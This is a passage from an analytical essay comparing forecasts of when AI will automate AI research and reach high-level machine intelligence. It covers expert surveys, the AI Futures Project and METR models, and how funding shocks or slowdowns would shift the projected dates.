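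The forecasts also depend on how AI Impacts phrased the question. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop still seems to be real, because even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

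Both groups also had to assume no major disruption to science, but the full wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) doesn't define "major". Respondents probably allowed for an ordinary recession, but they had to leave out the risk of a world war or a collapse in research funding. The 2047 forecast therefore applies only if the worst funding shocks don't happen.

The question about occupations lacked this condition, but fear of disruption can't plausibly explain all of the 69-year gap, because respondents would have had to expect interruptions lasting decades. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap.

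In all three rounds, most respondents thought progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. This is weak evidence of superexponential growth, because steady exponential growth can give the same impression and the typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years.

### What researchers thought money had contributed

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts also asked respondents to imagine that the previous decade of AI research had been short of something, and reported their median answers.

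| Change over the past decade | Median loss of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

Taken literally, respondents' answers imply that with half the funding, AI would have made 3.5 fewer years of progress over the decade. The proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues predicts a far smaller loss. In that model, a field that always had half as much compute would reach each level one doubling time late, or about six to ten months at recent growth rates. Respondents may have thought that money buys more than compute, or may not have been thinking in terms of exponential growth.

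The hardware answer suggests the second explanation. On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold fall in cost is 54% of a 20-fold fall. Even if AI progress had depended only on cheaper hardware, the smaller fall would have reduced progress by 46%, but the median answer was 60%. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023, cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input, but so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood. I don't trust the ranking more than the numbers, because it also compares unlike things. The hardware question roughly halved a growth rate, whereas the funding question halved a level, and neither describes a sudden cut.

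### How much depends on superexponential growth

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group published it alongside Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, in which each doubling of time horizon might take 10% less time than the last.

Critics objected that this rule largely determines the forecast, whatever the measurements of AI's current abilities. In the earlier worked example, the length of task AI can do becomes infinite after 70 months whether it starts at one hour or one second. Starting at one second instead of one hour would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by less than two years under the 10% rule, compared with almost seven years under steady exponential growth. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes, but still disagreed about the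 method.

AI Futures Project replaced the forecast in December 2025 with its *AI Futures Model*. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in investment slows the projected growth. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. The main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff.

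The table shows how far the date moves when only the type of growth changes. The second row uses the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

| Forecast | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecast, superhuman coder | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, automated coder | 2029 | 2034 |

The choice of trend matters more in the newer model, probably because AI helps less in that model before coding is fully automated, and so makes up for less of the slowdown from a slower trend. The recent pace matters about as much. With a doubling time of four months, Kokotajlo's date under an exponential trend moves from 2034 to 2030.

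With Lifland's settings, the new model's central date for a superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the old model's. The delay came more from better modelling than from new evidence. About two of the five years came from reducing the expected help from AI, because the old model had ignored the rising difficulty of finding ideas and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before that point. Slower growth in compute and staff and counting the compute that experiments need each added about a year, and new estimates of the trend added the remaining year.

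Kokotajlo still preferred superexponential growth for theoretical reasons, but he didn't think the speed-up since 2024 was good evidence for it. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and he attributed this to temporary growth in reinforcement learning. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but none had appeared in ECI scores by November 2026.

### Forecasting from coding speed instead

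New evidence then moved the dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that relies much less on the shape of the time-horizon curve. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

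months to automated coder = T × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)).

Here U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and *T* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimates that U₀ is 2, U₁ is 20 and *T* is 5 months, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Assumption | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
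| Automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Uplift doubles every 10 months | 42 |
| Today's uplift is only 1.04 | 44 |

METR measured a 4% uplift (a factor of 1.04) in its follow-up experiment with programmers, and Kokotajlo treats this as roughly a lower bound. Even with that value, the forecast date moves by less than two years. The doubling time is the weak point because it comes mostly from Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. Kokotajlo allowed for bias in these estimates, but if staff became more enthusiastic over time, the trend would look too steep.

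A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. However, the same few people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Revenue would also be a poor guide to AI progress during a recession, when customers might cut spending while the models kept improving.

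### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa thought that the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to time horizon. He found that changing the parameter for superexponential growth could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters and leaves time horizon out. Research output is

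R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, *C* is compute, and α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the effective workforce and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The share *f* follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%.

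Kwa chose conservative assumptions for the model, ruling out full automation and superexponential growth in time horizon, but the median date for 99% automation was still 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

The wall he describes includes both slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 and a lack of new methods worth spending money on. A long funding shock could cause the slower growth. The model is sensitive to compute because AI labour has strongly diminishing returns. With α at about 0.2 and ζ at about 0.7, the middle of Kwa's ranges, automating 99% of tasks raises research output only about 2.6-fold, while ten times as much compute raises it about fivefold.

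METR's later findings at Anthropic fit these settings poorly. If AI help alone had made research 1.7 times as fast by autumn 2026, the effective workforce would have to be about 12 times as large, which requires 92% automation. With the same middle values, the model doesn't reach that level until about 2029. Unless something else caused much of the speed-up, either automation at Anthropic is well ahead of the model or AI labour counts for more than Kwa assumed. More advanced automation would move the 2032 date earlier, but a larger weight on labour would matter less, since Kwa found that it had only a modest effect.

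### Forecasts of a threefold speed-up

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on general questions, to estimate the chance of a sharp acceleration. This meant effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

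| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a threefold speed-up | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition about month-long projects removed most of the disagreement, mainly because the superforecasters changed their minds. Good scores on day-long research tasks would not have had this effect, since many participants already expected them by 2027. There were so few participants that a couple of different answers could have noticeably moved either median.

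The period hasn't ended, but the speed-up is already closer than these odds suggest. The ECI's trend since September 2024 is about 2.3 times as steep as the earlier trend for non-reasoning models, or nearly three times if the trend line ends at November's unusually high record. The ECI doesn't measure effective compute directly, so it can't settle the bet.

Experts have underestimated progress elsewhere too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed, although later sets could be harder.

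However, we can't tell whose long-term dates are right from how accurate their short-term forecasts are. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a similar exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted 2025 about equally well. People who expect the same benchmark scores next year can still disagree about how much real work a model with those scores could do.

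### How forecasts treat recessions, wars and political limits

| Forecast | Result | Treatment of outside shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, HLMI | 2047 | Excludes major disruption to science |
| 2023 survey, all occupations | 2116 | Leaves it to respondents |
| *AI 2027* forecast | 2027 or 2028 | Excludes catastrophes, imposed slowdowns and serious supply problems |
| AI Futures Model, mid-2026 | About 2028 for Kokotajlo | Includes gradual limits on compute and staff, excludes political slowdowns |
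| Kwa's model | 2032 | Includes slower compute growth after 2029, excludes a wall or deliberate slowing |
| Pilot study | 8% to 20% before 2029 | Leaves it to forecasters |

Both models include a gentle slowdown, but neither central forecast includes a crash in which investors suddenly withdraw. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which growth gradually declines.

Forecasters also adjust the models' results by judgement, but usually for other reasons. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. The AI Futures Project later admitted that its documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns that its forecasters hadn't really made. Since mid-2026 its dates have applied only if development goes as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who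 thinks a war or strict regulation is likely has reason to expect later dates than the group publishes.

The length of the delay depends mostly on how long the shock lasts. One of the group's forecasters puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, a crash that delayed the automated coder by two years would lower the 2035 figure to 72%. With a 40% chance of such a crash, the overall figure would be about 77%, only about three points lower than the original forecast.

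A permanent halt to compute growth would slow progress far more. In the AI Futures Model run described earlier, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 cut the average pace of progress to a quarter of normal. By 2035, developers would have made only about two years' worth of normal progress. The chance of an automated coder by then would equal the forecaster's current estimate for January 2029, which is below 60%. The compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled falls between these cases, delaying AI's ability to do month-long tasks by four years.

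### Why the timing of a shock matters

A funding shock should delay AI milestones more if it comes before AI does much of the research. Suppose compute stops growing for two years. If 80% of progress depends on compute growth, later milestones arrive about 19 months late. If AI researchers running on existing chips have become so productive that only 20% of progress depends on compute growth, the delay is about five months.

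*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a conservative scenario in which training compute stops growing just as AI matches human researchers, and better software doesn't speed up research. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year for the next decade, or roughly ten-million-fold in total. The scenario assumes that companies keep adding compute to run the AI researchers, so a crash that stopped all chip purchases would remove much of that growth.

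Late shocks cause little delay only if AI labour can make up for missing compute, and the evidence so far can't establish whether it can. In Kwa's model, compute stays just as important however much of the research AI does. A company could then have millions of capable AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

A crash this month would cause a shortage of compute mainly from 2028, so its effect also depends on how advanced AI is by then. Kokotajlo forecasts that developers will have an automated coder at about that time, so the shortage would come too late to delay it much. On Kwa's forecast, the shortage would begin about four years before AI could do 99% of AI research, and the delay could be long. People who expect rapid acceleration therefore have less reason to worry about a crash than people who expect slower progress.

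### From automated AI research to HLMI

None of these model milestones is HLMI. The AI Futures Project's broadest milestone short of superintelligence is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means being able to automate 95% of American remote-work jobs, a category that excludes nursing, plumbing and most factory work. The 2025 forecasting exercise, which had a median of 2030, also covered only cognitive tasks, though its organisers called the milestone HLMI. Comparing that median with the 2047 date from the researcher survey would exaggerate how far opinion has moved.

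In 2023, the surveyed researchers expected machines to be able to take over the job of AI researcher later than that of surgeon, and later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) itself. In the newer models, AI research is instead among the first jobs automated. If that is right, the survey dates probably leave out much of the help AI could give in developing HLMI. The respondents did consider such help after HLMI, giving a median 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of it.

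The same respondents expected HLMI to arrive before AI solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help. OpenAI's model did so in October 2026, and HLMI still hasn't arrived. Mathematics turned out to be easier for AI, relative to everything else people do, than they expected, probably in part because a computer can check a proof. Developers have no comparable way to check a business strategy or career advice, because the results may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

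Faster AI research might solve that problem, but in the AI Futures Model, automating coding doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's settings, improvements in AI's research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed take 20% longer than the last. Each doubling took less time than the last in only 38% of simulations. In the rest, continued acceleration needed more compute or other improvements, so developers would still need money after automating coding.

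Automating physical work would take even more investment, because somebody has to build the robots and test them in homes, hospitals and building sites. HLMI also requires the robots to be cheaper than human workers. Better AI could improve their design, but a factory would still need investors, materials and permission to build. A crash after AI research is automated might therefore barely slow new software but still delay HLMI by years.
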